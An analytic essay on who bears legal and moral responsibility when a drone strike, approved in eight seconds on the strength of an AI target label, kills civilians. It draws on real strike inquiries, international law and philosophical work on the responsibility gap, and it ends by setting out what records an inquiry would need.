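A German case shows how an honest but mistaken belief can protect a commander from prosecution. In September 2009 the Taliban hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, which then got stuck in a river. The German commander, Colonel Georg Klein, ordered American jets to bomb them. According to Geographical Imaginations, the pilots saw crowds on their screens and proposed scattering them with a show of force, but Klein overruled them. He declared that troops were in contact with the enemy, although his base was 10 km away. The crowds included villagers whom the Taliban had asked to siphon off fuel, and estimates of the civilian dead run from 60 to more than 140. German prosecutors closed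 the case in 2010 because they concluded that Klein had believed only insurgents were there.

National military law can punish carelessness directly. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar, killing four. The Air Force first charged him with involuntary manslaughter but found him guilty only of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and docked about $5,700 of his pay. An army could punish the operator in the truck case the same way, but few armies prosecute their own soldiers for mistakes in combat.

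The ICC is also unlikely to try a Ukrainian pilot soon. Ukraine joined in January 2025, but declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. Ukrainian courts would have to handle such a case.

### The commander who set the ratio

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their control if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable for crimes they should have known about, which is a lower standard than the one for the operator. But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and an operator's honest mistake is not a crime, so the doctrine does not cover a superior who caused the mistake by giving the operator too much to do.

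The commander could still be guilty because of their own decisions. If the commander knew that operators were approving targets in eight seconds and that several of those strikes had hit the wrong vehicles, but kept the arrangement, that would be evidence of recklessness. This gives commanders a reason not to measure errors, because a unit that never counts its wrong strikes produces no reports that could prove what its commander knew.

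Discipline is easier to apply than criminal prosecution. Commanders who plan attacks have their own duty to take feasible precautions, and an army can reprimand or remove an officer for neglecting it without proving a crime.

### The state that employs them

A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, including acts that go beyond their orders. A claimant has to show that the state broke a rule, but not that any individual meant to break it.

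The commission that settled claims from the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia applied this principle to an air attack. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian city of Mekele. The commission thought that inexperienced staff might have loaded the wrong target data into the aircraft's computers, and it did not find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians. It still held Eritrea liable in 2004, because Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions. In the truck case, a state could likewise be liable for relying on a wrong label even if neither the operator nor the commander had committed a crime. But if the army had done everything feasible to check the target, the mistake would not break the rule, and the state would owe nothing.

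Claims like Ethiopia's are normally between states, so a family's outcome depends on whether a government takes up its case. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranians who died when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, or about $249,000 for each victim. The payment was part of the settlement of a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, and the United States did not accept legal liability.

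### Buyers, testers and developers

Families of the Vincennes victims also sued the American government and the companies that had built the ship's combat system. An American appeals court rejected the suit in 1992 because the law does not allow claims over combat activities. The family in the truck would probably also lose a suit against the company that wrote the label software, at least in an American court.

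The developer faces greater legal risk from its customer, the army. If it hid test results showing that the software confused farm trucks with military ones, the army could sue, and prosecutors could bring fraud charges. If it disclosed them, more of the blame falls on the officials who accepted the software and the commander who used it among farms. Officials who approved the software without testing it with one operator supervising five aircraft also share responsibility, because they never learned how people would use it under those conditions. They are unlikely to end up in court, but an inquiry can identify them if their names are on the approval.

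### What happened after Uruzgan, Kabul and Gaza

The penalties announced after the three strikes were all administrative.

| Strike | Penalties | Payments to victims or families |
|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Four senior officers reprimanded, two junior officers admonished | $5,000 for each death, $3,000 for each injury |
| Kabul, 2021 | None | Promised in 2021, still unpaid in May 2023 |
| World Central Kitchen, Gaza, 2024 | Two officers dismissed from their posts, three commanders reprimanded | None announced with the penalties |

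After Uruzgan, General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including brigade and battalion commanders. The Los Angeles Times reported that a formal reprimand usually ends an officer's career. U.S. Forces Afghanistan described the reprimands as an administrative measure that might go into the officers' permanent records after they replied. Admonishments stayed in local files.

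McHale's inquiry criticised the Predator crew most harshly, but it was an Army investigation and could not recommend discipline for Air Force personnel. In its own review, the Air Force conceded that the crew's "faulty communications clouded the picture" but disagreed with the Army about the crew's conduct, finding no improper bias towards attacking. According to Geographical Imaginations, the Air Force released five of the review's 38 pages.

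After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said there was "not a strong enough case to be made for personal accountability", as TRT World's *'God will punish them'* reported. General McKenzie had called himself "fully responsible" for the strike, but the Pentagon did not discipline him either. Euronews (2021) reported that the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, had approved two senior generals' recommendations for improving strike operations.

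The Pentagon had also promised the Ahmadi family money and help to relocate. The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023) reported that some of the survivors had reached California, where a volunteer was raising money for their living costs because no payment had come. Drop Site News later found that the family still had not received any money and was living on food stamps. It explains that a condolence payment is neither compensation nor an admission of fault, so the military can decide whether and when to pay.

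The Israeli army acted fastest, announcing four days after the World Central Kitchen strike that it had dismissed the brigade's chief of staff and its fire support commander. It also reprimanded the brigade commander, the division commander and the head of Southern Command. Four months later, Binskin reported that the army's top lawyer was still deciding whether to open a criminal investigation.

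Payments after American strikes have varied widely. The Intercept reports that earlier condolence payments in Afghanistan ranged from $131 to $35,000, with most around a few thousand dollars. Congress has authorised $3 million a year for such payments since 2020, but The Intercept (2024) reports that the Pentagon made one payment in 2021 and none in 2020 or 2022. The United Nations concluded in September that most civilian victims of the 2001–2021 war in Afghanistan had received no justice, reparation or acknowledgement, according to *Afghanistan war victims left 'without justice', UN says* (2026), an AFP report.

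### Does the software leave nobody responsible?

Some philosophers argue that machines make the problem worse, because a machine's decision may have no responsible author. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for an event only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do about them. With an ordinary product, the instructions pass control from the maker to the user. A user who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap.

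One of his examples resembles one-to-many control. A system diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places that have no senior pathologist. A human expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if such experts were available, nobody would need the system. Armies likewise give one operator five bombers because they are short of people, and then rely on that operator to check the software.

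Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against autonomous weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He imagines an aircraft with advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers three candidates for the blame:

- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong people, and they cannot predict the choices of a system that learns.
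- The commander sent the aircraft but did not control its choice. Sparrow thinks that punishing the commander becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous.
- The machine cannot answer for the deaths because punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer, and a machine cannot suffer in a way that would satisfy a grieving relative.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to answer for them. He concludes that using the weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

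The truck case is less extreme, because a person approved the strike. Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the problem for now, but adds that a version of it remains if the person relies crucially on an AI's information, as with a fighter pilot whose display marks each aircraft as friend or foe. The operator who trusted a label for eight seconds is in much the same position.

Several philosophers reject Sparrow's argument, including in *Autonomous Killer Drones* (2016). Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers that the military chain of command already divides responsibility between people at different levels, and that autonomous weapons can fit into it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that the argument rests on an incoherent assumption.

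The critics seem to be right about software that stays fixed between updates. Testers can measure how often it mislabels trucks, even though nobody could have predicted that it would mislabel this one. Similarly, an artillery officer does not know where each shell will land but is still responsible for firing near a village. If nobody has tested the software in a particular kind of place, somebody still decided to use it there. Matthias's argument is more convincing for software that keeps learning during a war, because the error rate measured in testing may no longer apply.

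Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This answers Sparrow's objection about fairness, because the officer has agreed to it. But a criminal court could not convict someone based on such an agreement. The promise would also need a fixed penalty, such as loss of command, since General McKenzie accepted full responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike and was not punished.

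### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of a complex automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble, and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators made serious mistakes, but they were acting on wrong information.

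Elish also describes the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. When she wrote, the safety driver faced possible criminal charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The three military strikes do not follow this pattern closely. The official penalties fell on commanders and staff officers, or on nobody. Public criticism of the Uruzgan strike fits Elish's idea better. According to Geographical Imaginations, most critics relied on the published transcript of the Predator crew's conversations, and some held the crew solely responsible for the deaths. The crew's squadron commander protested that the air controller on the ground had pressed for an attack before the crew did. One law review article blamed the lead video screener, a contractor who had been cautious.

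An operator can also feel too little responsibility. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that a weapon's interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from their actions. She cites the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority told participants to give another person fake electric shocks that they believed were real. When they could see the victim, 70% refused, compared with 35% when the victim was elsewhere. She suggests that an operator may pass responsibility to the computer as if it were another member of the team.

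Drone video complicates this, because the operator is far away but often sees the victims. Some American crews report symptoms of trauma, so working through a screen does not always protect people from distress over what they have done. Cummings's worry probably applies more to an operator who looks at a labelled truck for eight seconds than to one who watches a family's house for a day.

Cummings and Elish also look to design to explain accidents. The report on cadets by Kahn and colleagues treats the Vincennes disaster as a case of a crew rejecting correct information, which puts most of the blame on the crew. Cummings puts much of it on the designers of a display that did not show how fast the airliner was climbing or descending, so sailors had to work it out on paper or in their heads during combat. Operators of the Patriot missile system that shot down friendly aircraft had ten seconds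 to veto the computer's choice and, by Cummings's account, too little training. An army that allows so little time limits how much responsibility its operators can bear.

The threat of blame may still do some good. Cummings describes a flight-simulator experiment in which people who had to justify their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors and performed better overall. The benefit came from having to explain a decision, which an army can require without punishing every bad outcome. She also warns that people take less responsibility when they work in a group, and recommends involving as few people as possible. This is a drawback of adding a second reviewer, though one who records a separate judgement has less opportunity to shift responsibility to the first.

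### Dividing the blame for the truck

Assigning five aircraft to one operator does not by itself explain the eight seconds. In the earlier fan-out example, evenly spaced arrivals left about 12.5 minutes for each strike. Even if all five bombers arrived together with ten minutes of spare battery, the operator could spend two and a half minutes on each of the first four before turning to the last.

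An inquiry would therefore have to find out why the operator took eight seconds to approve the strike, because who is to blame depends on the reason. The superior may have ordered simultaneous strikes or praised fast approvals. The aircraft may have arrived late with almost no battery left, or the operator may have grown used to accepting labels.

| What the inquiry finds | Who bears most of the blame |
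|---|---|
| The picture clearly showed children, and nothing else needed attention | The operator |
| The picture was too poor to judge, but the rules allowed approval on the label alone | The commander who wrote the rules |
| Four other aircraft were waiting with batteries nearly empty | The commander who set the ratio and launch times |
| Tests had shown that the software mislabelled farm trucks, and nobody told the unit | The officials who accepted it, or the developer if it hid the results |
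| The unit's usual approval time was eight seconds, and its reports showed this | The commander, and superiors who read the reports |

Several rows can apply to the same strike. If the picture clearly showed children while four aircraft were waiting for approval, the operator and the commander are both at fault. The commander's fault does not excuse the operator, who can refuse to approve a target they cannot judge. That argument holds only if refusing is a realistic choice, and an operator whose superior complains about every lost sortie is less free to refuse than the rules suggest.

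### Records that could settle it

An inquiry can separate these explanations only if the control station saved the right information at the time. Four records matter most.

The first is the image as the operator saw it, with the same compression, zoom and software markings. Investigators who watch a sharper copy on a large screen, already knowing that a family died, will see things that the operator could not. Officers who watched the Uruzgan video afterwards reportedly had little doubt that it showed women and children. Geographical Imaginations questions this judgement, since those officers probably knew about the casualties when they watched. Only two frames of the video have been released, showing the missile strike and its aftermath.

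A fairer test would mix the same eight seconds of video, with the same label, in with other clips and show them to trained operators who do not know the outcome. If 15 out of 20 also approve the strike, the original operator acted as most colleagues would have, and the inquiry should look at the image, the label and the rules. With only 20 operators, though, the true share who would approve could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten.

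The station should also log when each feed was on the screen, when it was enlarged, and when the operator pressed the button. These times show the longest the operator could have looked, which may be more than they actually did. Investigators can learn more by comparing the log with hundreds of other approvals. If the operator approved this strike in eight seconds but normally took 90, something unusual happened on this occasion, but if everybody in the unit normally took eight, the problem extends to the whole unit.

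The record also needs to include the software's label, confidence score and version. An updated version may label the same picture differently, and investigators could then wrongly conclude that the operator had ignored a correct label.

The last is everything else that needed the operator's attention then: aircraft waiting, battery levels, alerts, unread messages and any order to hurry. In Uruzgan, much of this came through text chat, with several windows open at once at the command posts and the crew's station. Geographical Imaginations found only scattered references to those messages in the public file. The file also has no testimony from the sensor operators, who ran the camera. McHale's team asked to interview them, and their squadron replied that it would need 48 hours to rearrange the shifts.

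Memory is less reliable than such logs. The Uruzgan witnesses contradicted one another, and investigators formally warned several that they suspected them of giving false testimony. Delay makes memory even less reliable, and the two command posts took 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties that they should have reported immediately.

Records can also mislead by covering only part of the chain of decisions, as the published Uruzgan transcript did. A bomber station's log of every operator click would mislead in the same way if it left out who set the ratio of drones to operators, who chose the launch times or who approved the software. The same file needs to record who made each of those decisions, when and why. Somebody outside the unit should hold a copy, because the people who might be at fault should not control the evidence.
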